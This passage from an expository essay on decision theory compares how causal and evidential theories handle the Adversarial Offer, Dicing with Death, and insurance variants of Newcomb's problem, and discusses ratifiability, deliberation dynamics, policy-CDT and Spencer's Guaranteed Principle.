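A buyer could make himself unpredictable by tossing a coin to choose a box. Under the original rules, at least one box holds $3. If the seller can't predict the coin, the buyer has at least an even chance of getting $3 for his $1, so he gains at least 50 cents on average. An evidential buyer would therefore toss the coin.

CDT gives the buyer no reason to choose by tossing a coin. The toss doesn't affect what is in the boxes, so its causal value is the average of the values of the two boxes, which cannot exceed the value of the better one. If the boxes look equally good, CDT permits him to toss the coin, but it also permits him to settle every tie by alphabetical order, which a seller can predict. The seller may also be able to prevent ties by always adding a cent to box 1. Some revised versions of CDT do require randomizing.

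The seller can also discourage randomizing by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomize. She may be able to predict his decision to toss a coin as well as any other decision, even if she can't predict how the coin will land. But a causal buyer may then refuse to buy anything, because he no longer knows that at least one box holds money. Let r be his credence that she predicted randomizing. The causal value of the better box is now only guaranteed to be at least 1.5(1 − r) − 1 dollars, which is negative if r is above one third. If r is 0.5 and he thinks she is equally likely to have predicted either box otherwise, each box is worth −$0.25 to him, so he buys neither.

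Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two ways around this. In one, the seller fills the boxes by the usual rule but watches the buyer and removes the money if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing could now cause the boxes to be empty, which under CDT is a reason not to toss. She doesn't need to be sure of catching him. Tossing was never better than buying the better box, so even a small chance of losing the money makes it worse. The causal buyer therefore picks a box without the coin, as in the original offer, and loses money on average.

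In the other variant, the seller leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomize, and otherwise puts more money in the boxes she fills. If the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that both are empty, $5 in each filled box gives the better box a causal value of at least 0.25 × $5 − $1 = $0.25. If the seller is 90% accurate, she pays out at most one time in ten and gains at least 50 cents per sale on average.

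In Newcomb's problem, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the agent randomizes. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects to such penalties and compares them to penalizing an agent for using logarithms while deliberating. The comparison works less well for the Adversarial Offer, because a seller who wants to make money has a reason to discourage coin tosses.

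### Dicing with Death

Ahmed's Dicing with Death adds a merchant to Death in Damascus. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a fair coin to decide whether the man goes to Aleppo or stays in Damascus. Randomizing carries no penalty beyond the fee. Death can predict whether the man will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land.

Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the argument with survival worth 10 and death worth 0. If q is the man's credence that Death will be in Damascus, CDT assigns these values:

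- Going to Aleppo: 10q
- Staying in Damascus: 10(1 − q)
- Paying for the coin toss: 5 minus the fee

The values of the two cities sum to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, and CDT therefore never recommends paying for the coin. EDT recommends paying because the coin raises the man's chance of survival from almost nothing to one half. Ahmed considers paying the only rational choice.

The proof has the same form as the one for the Frustrater, with the coin toss in place of the envelope. The proof also limits how much a coin could help the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. If using the coin cost him a cent, CDT would never recommend it, even if it turned an average loss of 25 cents into an average gain of at least 49 cents.

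Lu replies that it is hard to see how Death could predict the man's choice but not the coin. Deliberation leaves the man equally inclined toward both cities, so something arbitrary has to break the tie, and the outcome seems as random to him as a coin toss. Lu argues that statistics on the man's past behavior would be of little use, since he has never been in this situation before, and that a simulation of his reasoning would stop at the same tie. But a simulation that included whatever breaks the tie could go further, so Lu's argument doesn't prove that Death can't predict the choice.

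Lu also thinks people misread the case, and compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The kicker has a device that randomizes the kick's direction but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches the kicker's movements before diving, the device spoils his prediction and CDT recommends it. If he chooses a side when the kicker walks onto the field and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the kicker gains nothing by using the device and still gets the scar. Lu considers Death more like the goalkeeper with closed eyes, since his appointment book is already written. An evidential theorist would use the device in both cases, because it raises the chance of scoring from 1% to 50%, so the comparison is unlikely to persuade anyone who sides with Ahmed.

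In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz considers cases where Death can predict how the coin lands, how the man's indecision is resolved, both, or neither. The table assumes that a causal agent stays undecided between the cities until something breaks the tie.

| What Death can predict | CDT's average result | EDT's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
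| Only how indecision is resolved | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does better only when Death can predict how the man's indecision is resolved but not how the coin lands. Even then, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends staying undecided, because an undecided man can be certain that Death will find him. No choice is stable either, so Schwarz suggests that decision theory may recommend nothing, or may need an additional rule. Schwarz concedes that this is "a little awkward", but this type of case matters most for the Adversarial Offer, where the seller profits if she can predict how a causal buyer settles on a box.

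### Which problems could really occur

Neal's paper, published in August 2026, examines which of these problems could occur without fantastic technology. Neal argues that Newcomb's problem could, because EDT and CDT already disagree when the predictor is barely better than chance. A predictor could sort people into categories using their history and an examination, and record how often people in each category take one box. Suppose half the participants are in a category where 60% take one box, and the other half are in a category where 40% do. The predictor would be right 60% of the time if it predicted one box for everyone in the first category and two boxes for everyone in the second.

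In a genuine Newcomb problem, participants cannot work out the prediction for themselves. Neal discusses a philosophy student who knows that the predictor asked only whether she studied philosophy. If she also knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, she can infer that the opaque box is empty, and even evidential decision theory then recommends taking both.

Neal argues that Newcomb Insurance, Ahmed's original insurance case, could not occur in this way. Suppose an agent chooses its boxes and its bet as a single plan. Under CDT it should plan to bet that the predictor was wrong, but it still has to decide how many boxes to take. With this bet, taking one box pays $75 for certain, while taking both pays $175 if the predictor expected one-boxing but loses $25 if she expected two-boxing. As the agent leans toward taking both boxes, it becomes more confident that she expected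 this, so taking one looks better, and the reverse happens as it leans toward taking one.

Neal imagines such an agent with a display showing "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. The agent's choice is whichever number is showing when time runs out, but it does not know exactly when that will be. It presses the button whenever its preference changes, and a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair can alter the timing of a press and so the final choice. Neal concludes that a predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts in detail to reach even 80% accuracy. On this view, an agent that follows CDT ends up randomizing mentally, so forbidding it to randomize effectively forbids it to use CDT.

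The argument is weaker against the agent Ahmed had in mind. That agent foresees that it will bet that the predictor was right, so it can settle on either choice. Neal acknowledges this but doubts that a careful agent would let its first impressions of the problem determine its choice.

Neal leaves open whether the argument extends to the Adversarial Offer. The buyer there has no stable choice, but the seller needs only more than 50% accuracy, compared with more than 75% in Ahmed's case. Neal notes that different odds would lower Ahmed's figure. Changing his mind repeatedly protects the buyer only if, given everything the seller knows about him, he is equally likely to end up with either box. If he were even slightly more likely to settle on the box he considered first, she could profit.

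Like the buyer, people playing rock-paper-scissors for money have a reason to be unpredictable, and most of them fail. Experiments on the game did not test one-off choices made after long hesitation, so some buyers may be as unpredictable as Neal's argument requires. But to show that the Adversarial Offer could never work, a causal theorist would need every causal buyer to be that unpredictable, including one who soon tires of deliberating and takes the box on the left.

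## Ratifiable choices and self-revising deliberation

Each time a buyer's inclination changes, he gets new evidence about what the seller predicted. Many causal theorists think he should use this evidence before he acts, rather than buy whichever box looked better when he first heard the offer. They disagree about what he should do if every choice looks wrong once he is confident of making it.

### Testing an act against itself

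An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent is confident of performing it. To test an act A, the agent uses its credences conditional on A to value every available act B:

U(B, given A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B, K)

An option A is ratifiable if no alternative B scores higher than A under the credences the agent has conditional on choosing A. These credences depend on A, as in EDT, but stay fixed while the agent compares A with its alternatives, as in CDT. In Newcomb's problem, an agent confident of taking one box thinks that the opaque box probably contains the million and that taking both boxes would bring $1,000 more, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable because an agent confident of taking both boxes also thinks that doing so brings $1,000 more than taking one.

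Applying the test to the Adversarial Offer requires an assumption about the seller's errors. Suppose that when the buyer buys a box and she is wrong, she always expected him to buy the other one. When he declines and she is wrong, she is equally likely to have expected either box. The causal values are then:

| The buyer is confident he will | Box 1 | Box 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | $1.25 | $0 |
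| Buy box 2 | $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Buy neither | $1.63 | $1.63 | $0 |

In every row, the buyer prefers another act to the one he is confident he will choose. If he is confident that he will buy box 1, he would rather buy box 2. If he is confident that he will decline, he thinks there is a 75% chance that both boxes are full and knows that at least one is. Each box then has an 87.5% chance of holding $3, so paying $1 for one looks better than declining. None of the three options is ratifiable, and Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that ratifiability does not help a buyer who cannot randomize.

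This can change if the buyer is able to choose a box by tossing a fair coin. Suppose the seller foresees the toss but not how it will land, and is equally likely to have expected either box. Each box then has a 50% chance of holding $3 and a causal value of $0.50. Tossing the coin is also worth $0.50 and declining is worth nothing, so no option beats tossing, which makes it ratifiable. A theory that allows only ratifiable choices therefore requires the buyer to toss the coin, whereas ordinary CDT merely permits it.

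The 50/50 mixture fails the test if any of these conditions changes. If the seller predicts box 1 in 60% of the cases where the buyer tosses the coin, box 2 is worth 0.6 × $3 − $1 = $0.80, and he would rather buy it than toss. If she can predict the coin with 75% accuracy, tossing is worth −$0.25. If she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss, he would rather decline.

### Deliberating step by step

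A buyer without a coin can still let his deliberation inform his beliefs. Brian Skyrms modeled this process in the 1980s. As Pacuit summarizes it in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, deliberating may produce information that bears on the expected utilities, so the agent updates its credences and calculates again. The agent can decide on an act only if it is an equilibrium of this process, a point at which the calculation gives the agent no reason to change its mind.

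An online simulator, *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), uses one of Skyrms's rules. The agent first works out the value of its present state of indecision, by averaging the causal values of the acts weighted by its credences that it will perform them. It then moves toward every act that beats this average. If x is its credence that it will perform an act, and c is the amount by which the act beats the average (or zero if it does not), the new credence is:

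(k × x + c) ÷ (k + the sum of c over all acts)

A higher constant k makes the agent more cautious, so he revises his credences more slowly. Suppose k = 1 and the buyer starts out 80% confident that he will buy box 1, 10% that he will buy box 2, and 10% that he will buy neither. He then thinks there is a 63.75% chance that the seller expected box 1. That makes box 1 worth about $0.09 and box 2 about $1.14, and the average weighted by his credences is about $0.18. Only box 2 beats the average, by about $0.95, so his credence that he will buy box 2 rises to (0.10 + 0.95) ÷ 1.95, or 54%.

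| Round | Credence: box 1 | Credence: box 2 | Credence: neither | Causal value of box 1 | Causal value of box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | $0.09 | $1.14 |
| 1 | 40.9% | 53.9% | 5.1% | $0.65 | $0.46 |
| 2 | 48.1% | 47.4% | 4.5% | $0.54 | $0.56 |
| 10 | 48.4% | 48.4% | 3.2% | $0.54 | $0.54 |
| 100 | 49.6% | 49.6% | 0.8% | $0.51 | $0.51 |

The buyer first overshoots toward box 2, then approaches a credence of 50% in taking each box, while his credence that he will decline slowly falls to zero. In the limit, each box has a causal value of $0.50. This is the only equilibrium, so his starting point doesn't affect where he ends up. A buyer who starts 80% confident that he will decline, with the rest split evenly between the boxes, is only 25% confident of declining after one round.

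The process also works when the seller adds a cent to box 1 to prevent a tie. The buyer leans very slightly toward box 1, which makes him slightly more confident that the seller predicted he would buy it. The boxes look equally good again when his credence that he will buy box 1 reaches about 50.3%.

### What the balance means

Armendt compares two theories that give this equilibrium a special role. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. On his theory, a rational agent must be in equilibrium when it decides. A "mixed" decision consists only in having the right credences about what one will do, so it requires no coin. James Joyce instead holds that an agent must use all the relevant information it can get for free before it decides. In an unstable problem, deliberation keeps supplying such information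 until the agent is in equilibrium. The agent then simply picks one of the options still tied for best.

Armendt thinks CDT needs neither requirement. On his view, the rational act is the one with the highest causal expected utility when deliberation stops, whether the agent has reached equilibrium, grown tired or run out of time. The buyer in the table should buy box 2 if he stops deliberating at the start and box 1 if he stops after the first round. Armendt adds that agents who can see where their deliberation is heading can take a shortcut and just pick.

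On all three views, the buyer buys a box. Declining is never his best option, and he has ruled it out by the time he reaches equilibrium. But something must determine which box he buys, and if the seller can predict that with 75% accuracy, the buyer's expected loss is still 25 cents.

He knows this in advance, so on the Monday before the sale he still pays 20 cents to cancel it. He also still regrets his purchase as soon as he sees which box he has picked. Joyce and Armendt accept that an agent may foresee such regret and still act rationally, but Arntzenius revised CDT to avoid foreseeable regret.

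### Staying undecided

In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz attributes the problem to how Skyrms values indecision. Skyrms takes the weighted average of the options' causal values, which is wrong if someone can predict how the indecision will end. Suppose that in Death in Damascus, dying is worth −10 and surviving 0. A man evenly torn between the cities gives each a causal value of −5, so Skyrms's method values his indecision at −5. But if Death can foresee where he will end up, he is certain to die, and his indecision is worth −10.

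Schwarz treats indecision as a state of mind that causes acts, much as a decision does, except that the agent cannot tell in advance which act will follow. Replying to a comment on *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz distinguishes choosing an act, which involves forming an intention, from merely performing it. An agent can rationally choose only a ratifiable act. If no act is ratifiable, the agent should remain undecided, and some process below the level of conscious choice may then select an act.

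Schwarz applies this to the opt-out version of the Adversarial Offer. If the seller can foresee the buyer's decisions but not how his indecision ends, the buyer should stay undecided on Tuesday. Like a buyer who tosses an unpredictable coin, he then expects to gain at least 50 cents, so he should refuse to pay the 20 cents on Monday. He does better than an evidential buyer, who declines both offers and gains nothing.

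This reply requires the seller to have no insight at all into how he resolves his indecision. Suppose her accuracy about that is r, and she always expects one box or the other. Staying undecided is then worth:

3(1 − r) − 1 = 2 − 3r dollars

An evenly torn buyer still gives each box a causal value of $0.50. At r = 50%, indecision is also worth $0.50 and is stable. At 60%, it is worth only $0.20, so buying either box outright looks better to him, although he would regret that too. At 75%, it is worth −$0.25, and even declining looks better. Indecision is therefore unstable whenever the seller does better than chance, even though it remains profitable until r reaches two thirds.

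In a comment under Schwarz's post, Gallow objects to treating indecision as an option. If a foreseeable state of indecision is added to the options, the deliberational theory gives it no weight, because it is a bad option. But the equilibrium the theory recommends is a state of indecision between the other options, so the theory seems both to require and to forbid indecision. Schwarz agrees that indecision is not an option, but maintains that a theory recommending it must still take its disadvantages into account.

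### When there is no equilibrium

If the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision ends, the offer has no equilibrium by Schwarz's standard. Schwarz thinks declining is intuitively better than buying, in which case the problem would disappear. But he also finds it understandable to say that the norms of rationality don't apply here, so no option is permitted or forbidden. On that view, a buyer who expects to buy a box anyway should pay the 20 cents on Monday. Schwarz does not count this as CDT leading the buyer to a sure loss, because CDT never permitted Tuesday's purchase.

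That defense helps the theory more than the buyer, who still has to do something on Tuesday. If rationality doesn't settle what he should do, it gives him no reason to decline. A buyer with a slight tendency to pick box 1 loses money without breaking any rule.

Schwarz considers other responses to problems without an equilibrium. Every option might be forbidden, which would make the situation a genuine dilemma, or it might be indeterminate what the agent may do, or a backup rule might settle these cases. Suppose Death is always right about where an undecided man will end up, but only 60% accurate when the man makes a firm decision. A firm decision gives him a 40% chance of surviving and indecision gives him none, so it seems he should decide on a city, even though neither choice is ratifiable.

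Once a theory permits unratifiable choices here, it is unclear why it should forbid them elsewhere. Schwarz illustrates this with a case where the only ratifiable act looks terrible. A man can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs, and the god Dionysos has probably foreseen where he will go. If Dionysos expected Aleppo or Damascus, he will wait in that city with a mildly unpleasant orgy. If he expected Homs, he will release a deadly gas in the other two cities. Another god will torture the man in Homs whatever Dionysos predicted.

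| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Going to Homs is ratifiable, because a man confident of going there expects gas in the other cities and would rather lose 20 than 25. Yet he could have expected to lose only 1 by going to Aleppo or staying in Damascus. Schwarz is unsure what to say about this. The man could defend going to Homs as two-boxers defend taking both boxes, by arguing that Dionysos has left him nothing better.

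As one alternative, Schwarz tentatively suggests assessing groups of options first. If the man is confident of going to Aleppo or Damascus, that pair looks much better to him than Homs. He could therefore rule out Homs and then, if indecision between the remaining cities is unstable, go to either one. This gives the intuitive answer, but it would not protect the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. If he is confident of buying one of the boxes but has no idea which, they are worth $0.50 each on average and declining is worth nothing, so such a rule would permit him to buy a box.

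### Too many equilibria

Ahmed's Psycho Insurance, in which an agent may press a button and then bet that the predictor foresaw its choice, has the opposite problem. Schwarz assumes that the predictor is practically infallible, even about how indecision ends, and finds three apparent equilibria:

- **Pressing, worth −$0.50.** The agent loses $1 on the button and wins 50 cents on the bet. Not pressing would have made the prediction wrong and cost $1.50 on the bet.
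- **Not pressing, worth $0.50.** The agent wins the bet. Pressing would have gained $1 on the button but lost $1.50 on the bet.
- **Being evenly torn, worth $0.** The agent is equally likely to end up with each of the results above. Choosing either act outright would be worth −$0.50 on average.

Schwarz prefers a theory he calls best-equilibrium CDT. It allows an agent to choose only the best of its ratifiable acts, ranked by their expected utility given that the agent chooses them. The agent should therefore leave the button alone and take the bet, as EDT recommends, and it never takes the sure loss of 50 cents.

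Ahmed's agent took the loss because it began with a credence above 0.5 that the predictor expected it to press. On Schwarz's theory, that credence should fall during deliberation, because once the agent sees that not pressing is the right choice, it becomes confident that it will not press and that the predictor foresaw this. Step-by-step deliberation would instead lead the agent to the sure loss, because its initial credence makes pressing look better and each revision makes it more confident that it will press. To avoid this, the agent has to compare the equilibria as wholes and ignore which one its current credences favor.

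Under what Schwarz calls permissive CDT, an agent may choose any ratifiable act. It seems to allow the agent to press, take the bet and lose 50 cents for certain, which Schwarz counts as a reason to prefer the best-equilibrium version.

He nevertheless doubts that pressing is ratifiable. The calculation assumes that if the agent had not pressed, it would still have bet on the predictor, but that depends on what it would then have believed. The same question arises for a two-boxer who is certain that the opaque box is empty. If he had taken only that box, he might have expected to find a million dollars in it, or he might have knowingly taken an empty box. Schwarz finds the second answer defensible. By the same reasoning, an agent confident of pressing could say that if it had not pressed, it would have thought the predictor was wrong and refused the bet. It would then have ended up with $0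 rather than −$0.50, so pressing would not be ratifiable.

The agent can use this reply only by supposing that it would have ignored the evidence from its own act. An agent that actually leaves the button alone will treat that as evidence and take the bet. Schwarz says only that it is not obvious whether the permissive theory allows the loss.

### Four families of causal theory

By now the label "CDT" covers theories that recommend different acts in the same problem. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that it names a family of views. What unites them is that an agent should choose an act that is better in every state it cannot affect, as two-boxing is. They disagree when each of two acts is better if the predictor expected it. Weatherson writes the payoffs of such a problem as follows, with a greater than c and d greater than b:

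| | Predicted Up | Predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | a | b |
| Down | c | d |

With a predictor who is almost never wrong, he finds four rules in the literature:

- **Best equilibrium.** Arntzenius and Gustafsson compare a with d, as EDT does.
- **Greatest improvement.** Gallow, Ralph Wedgwood, Abelard Podgorski and David Barnett compare a + b with c + d. This is equivalent to comparing a − c with d − b, the amounts by which each act beats the other when the predictor expected it.
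- **Either act.** Spencer and Fusco permit both.
- **Starting point.** For Joyce, the answer depends on how likely the agent initially thinks it is to choose each act.

In one of Weatherson's examples, a is 34, b is 40, c is 22 and d is 44. The first rule recommends Down, because d is greater than a. The second recommends Up, because a + b is 74 and c + d is only 66. Joyce's agent chooses Up if it starts out more than 25% confident that it will, because the two acts have equal causal value at 25%.

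Gallow explains the second rule in a comment on the Dionysos case. A choice is valuable because of how much it improves things, so the agent should choose the act that would give it the best news about that improvement. A man who goes to Aleppo expects to be 9 better off than if he had gone to Homs, while a man who goes to Homs expects to be only 5 better off than if he had gone to Aleppo. Gallow therefore rejects Homs. If the gas cost 30 instead of 25, a man who went to Homs would expect to be 10 better off, and Gallow would choose Homs.

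Both insurance cases have the same form as Weatherson's problem once the agent foresees its bet. In Ahmed's Insurance, taking both boxes loses $15 under either prediction. Taking one box gains $75 if the predictor expected that and loses $125 if she did not.

| Rule | Psycho Insurance | Ahmed's Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Best equilibrium | Doesn't press | Takes one box |
| Greatest improvement | Pressing and not pressing tie, at −$1 each | Takes both boxes, because −$30 is more than −$50 |
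| Either act | May press | May take both boxes |
| Starting point | Presses if its initial credence in a prediction of pressing is above 50% | Takes both boxes if its initial credence in a prediction of two-boxing is above 45% |

Only the first rule excludes the sure loss in both cases. It does so by ranking ratifiable acts according to their conditional expected utility, which evidential theorists use to rank all acts. Its defenders therefore have to explain why an agent should use that quantity to choose between ratifiable acts but not between one box and two in Newcomb's problem.

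The Adversarial Offer is harder to classify because it has three options and none is ratifiable. On both Arntzenius's and Joyce's accounts, deliberation leads the buyer to the only equilibrium, where he is indifferent between the boxes and buys one. On Joyce's account the outcome can depend on where deliberation starts, but here every starting point leads to that equilibrium.

The greatest-improvement rule also favors buying if the buyer compares the options in pairs. If he buys box 1, he expects to be 25 cents worse off than if he had declined. If he declines, he expects to be $1.63 worse off than if he had bought box 1. Neither choice improves on the other, but buying has the smaller expected shortfall. The two boxes tie, so he buys one of them.

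Other ways of extending this rule to three options could give a different answer. If the buyer compares each act only with its best alternative, buying a box falls short by $1.50, which is still less than the $1.63 for declining. But if the seller's errors are evenly split between the other two predictions, buying falls short by $1.88, so he declines.

The permissive rule, as Weatherson states it, applies only when at least one act is ratifiable. Fusco's deliberational model would leave the buyer undecided between the boxes. Spencer and Wells, however, hold that an agent in the Frustrater case must take the envelope, which corresponds here to keeping the dollar.

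## Judging whole plans, and using imprecise credences

More careful deliberation does not stop a predictable causal buyer from buying a box in the Adversarial Offer, or from paying 20 cents the day before to cancel the sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two other changes to CDT that preserve its recommendation to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem: evaluating whole plans instead of single acts, and using imprecise credences.

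### Policy-CDT

A policy fixes what an agent will do at every choice point it may reach. Under what Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT, the buyer does on Tuesday whatever he would have committed to on Monday if he could have. In the opt-out case he has four policies. As before, p₁, p₂ and p₀ are his credences that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and neither.

| Policy | Causal value on Monday |
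|---|---|
| Pay the fee | −$0.20 |
| Decline, then buy box 1 | 3(p₀ + p₂) − 1 dollars |
| Decline, then buy box 2 | 3(p₀ + p₁) − 1 dollars |
| Decline both offers | $0 |

Declining both offers leaves him 20 cents better off than paying, whatever is in the boxes. Policy-CDT therefore never recommends paying, and he avoids the sure loss.

But declining both offers isn't the best policy by causal standards. The seller filled the boxes on Sunday, so a commitment made on Monday could not change their contents, and at least one of the two policies of buying a box is worth $0.50 or more. The buyer therefore refuses to pay on Monday, buys a box on Tuesday and loses 25 cents on average. An ordinary causal buyer would have lost only the 20-cent fee. The original offer has just one choice, so a policy is the same as an act, and policy-CDT recommends buying a box there too.

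### The peppermint objection

Policy-CDT's recommendation depends on when we imagine the agent making its commitment. If this is just before the first decision in the problem, adding a trivial earlier decision can change the recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans the agent's brain, and on Saturday the agent faces Newcomb's problem, with a prediction based only on Friday's scan. On Thursday a causal agent would want to commit to taking one box, because the scan would detect the commitment. Policy-CDT therefore recommends taking one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, the agent's first decision comes after the scan, so policy-CDT recommends taking both boxes.

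Ordinary CDT avoids this problem because it considers only commitments the agent has actually made. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an agent that can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A causal agent signs if the prediction hasn't been made yet, and then takes one box because of the fine. It refuses to sign after the prediction.

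Policy-CDT's recommendation in the Adversarial Offer also changes if someone offers the buyer a peppermint on the Saturday before the seller makes her prediction. A commitment on Saturday could influence what she predicts, so committing to buy a particular box would be worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and committing to buy nothing would be worth $0. Policy-CDT therefore recommends that he keep his dollar. So whether a buyer who follows Policy-CDT loses money to the seller depends on whether he was offered a peppermint beforehand.

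Oesterheld and Conitzer connect the objection to a condition that Edward McClennen called separability, which says that the right choice in a situation doesn't depend on which decisions the agent faced earlier or could have faced. A causal theorist could satisfy separability by always imagining the commitment at the same point. But if that point comes before the prediction, the theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, which the repair was supposed to avoid. If it comes after the prediction, the buyer buys a box.

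It is also unclear whose decisions belong to a plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the fee. The couple share a bank account, hold the same beliefs and follow the same theory. If the husband's plan covers only his own decisions, it begins on Tuesday and he will buy a box. His wife foresees this and pays, so the couple lose 20 cents for certain. To prevent that, the theory would have to apply to plans that include other people's choices.

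Policy-CDT resembles the theory that Fisher (2020) defends in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. Fisher thinks that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either that theory or CDT over the other, and recommends choosing whichever better serves the purposes for which people actually use the idea of rationality.

### When planning makes an agent poorer

Schwarz uses a variant of Newcomb Insurance to argue that an agent shouldn't always want control over its whole plan, even though the buyer in the opt-out case pays because he can't control what he will do the next day. In Newcomb Insurance, the opaque box may hold $100, and a winning bet pays $25 if the agent bet that the predictor was right and $75 if it bet that she was wrong. Schwarz adds the option of tossing a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor always foresees the agent's choice, including a choice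 to toss the coin, but not how the coin lands.

An agent that makes one choice at a time can settle on taking one box and betting that the predictor was right, which pays $125. An agent that chooses a complete plan can't settle on that plan, because if it were confident of following it, it would expect $175 from taking both boxes and betting against the predictor. The only ratifiable plan is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, which pays $75 on average.

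Schwarz attributes the $50 difference to the predictor, who leaves the planner a box that is only 50% likely to be full. Whatever the box contains, the planner does at least as well as the other agent. Such cases are unusual, but a causal theorist who recommends planning because it leaves agents richer has to take them into account.

### The Guaranteed Principle

Spencer uses a choice between two rooms to argue that CDT conflicts with the Guaranteed Principle. Under this principle, a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees a sum to one that forces a smaller sum. A decision *guarantees* a sum if the agent knows that some particular option would yield it, and *forces* a sum if the agent knows that every option would.

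The principle rests on the idea that extra options never make a decision worse for a rational agent. Such an agent would rather be forced to take $40 than forced to take $35. If someone adds further options to the $40, the agent can ignore them, so it should still prefer that decision to the forced $35. The principle does not apply to people who expect to choose badly. In Spencer's example, a man has a lesion that makes him pick one of the worst options available, so he would be wise to avoid some sets of options.

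In Two Rooms, an agent who enters Room 1 gets $35. An agent who enters Room 2 faces the Frustrater, with its sure $40 in an envelope and $100 in two boxes. Spencer's argument has two premises:

1. If CDT is true, an agent who follows it strictly prefers Room 2 to Room 1.
2. An agent who follows CDT strictly prefers Room 1 to Room 2.

Together the premises imply that CDT is false. The first premise follows from the Guaranteed Principle, because Room 2 contains a sure $40 and, if CDT is true, rational agents follow CDT. Spencer expects causal theorists to accept the principle, which resembles their own argument for taking both boxes.

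The second premise requires a calculation. The agent knows that in Room 2 it would take one of the boxes, since CDT never recommends the envelope. Suppose it has a credence of 40% that box A holds the whole $100, 40% that box B does and 20% that each holds $50. Suppose also that if one box holds everything, the agent thinks it has only a 20% chance of taking that box. Entering Room 2 is then worth:

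0.4 × 0.2 × $100 + 0.4 × 0.2 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $26

This is less than the $35 in Room 1. If the predictor is almost perfect, entering Room 2 is worth almost nothing.

Spencer also considers a version of CDT on which an agent that won't enter Room 2 would be equally likely to take either box if it did enter, regardless of where the money was. If the agent's credence that it will enter is c and the predictor is almost perfect, entering is worth about 50(1 − c) dollars. This equals $35 when c is 30%, so the agent is then indifferent between the rooms. Indifference still violates the principle, which requires a strict preference for Room 2.

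According to Spencer, an agent who expects to take a box is right to choose Room 1. The mistake is being disposed to take a box at all, as with the buyer who pays to avoid Tuesday's sale. Spencer does not think that being exploitable is enough to make an agent irrational, and excuses the sure loss in Ahmed's Insurance as a conflict between the agent's earlier and later selves. That excuse does not apply here. If the agent thinks the two boxes are equally likely to hold the $100, both selves value each plan of taking a box at $50, the plan of taking the envelope at $40, and Room 1 at $35. Both rank every plan that goes through Room 2 above Room 1, yet the agent chooses Room 1.

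### Valuing present and future acts alike

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, traces this to CDT's use of unconditional probabilities for present acts and probabilities conditional on the act for future ones. If the predictor is reliable, an agent can therefore value the same box at $50 or more when standing in front of it and at close to nothing when outside the room.

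The conflict would disappear if the agent could choose a whole plan from outside, because entering Room 2 and taking a box would then be worth at least $50. Spencer replies that an agent at the doors can choose only a room, not a whole plan.

Gerard Rothfus proposed a plan-based version of CDT in 2022. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, it removes the discrepancy between present and future acts and so satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in Two Rooms. But satisfying the principle does not by itself make the agent richer. In Spencer's example, an agent that enters Room 2 because it values the boxes causally, and then takes a box, can expect $26 instead of the $35 it turned down.

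Rothfus also shows that the principle can fail even when the agent values present and future acts alike, if entering a room is evidence about what the room contains. Suppose Room 1 again pays $35, and Room 2 has a single box and an envelope with $40. A predictor who is 90% reliable put $100 in the box if she expected the agent to enter Room 2, and nothing otherwise. The agent is 80% confident that it will enter Room 1. Its credence that the box is full is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and taking the box has a present causal value of $26.

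The agent knows that if it entered Room 2, it would become 90% confident that the box was full, value the box at $90 and leave the envelope. If it values entering by the present causal value of what it would do there, entering is worth $26, so it chooses the $35, although Room 2 contains a sure $40. It would prefer a plan of entering and taking the envelope, but knows it would not carry that plan out.

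In the formal theory of Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, the agent values a later act causally but with the credences it will have by then, so entering Room 2 is worth $90. Under this rule, a later decision that offers a sure sum is always worth at least that sum, and the agent never violates the Guaranteed Principle. But the agent is too optimistic about its own future choices. In the opt-out case, it values Tuesday's offer at 50 cents or more, so it refuses to pay the fee and loses 25 cents on average, as under policy-CDT.

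In *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), Rothfus argues that the assumptions used to charge CDT and EDT with dynamic inconsistency support the same charge against every decision theory that meets two attractive conditions.

### Judging each option by its worst credences

The proof that a causal buyer should buy a box assumes that he has a single credence in each prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that this may be unrealistic. He might instead have a set of credence functions, each assigning its own probabilities to the three predictions. He could then calculate each option's causal value under every function and choose the option whose lowest value is highest.

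Suppose his set contains two functions. One assigns 75% probability to a prediction of box 1 and 25% to box 2, and the other reverses these figures.

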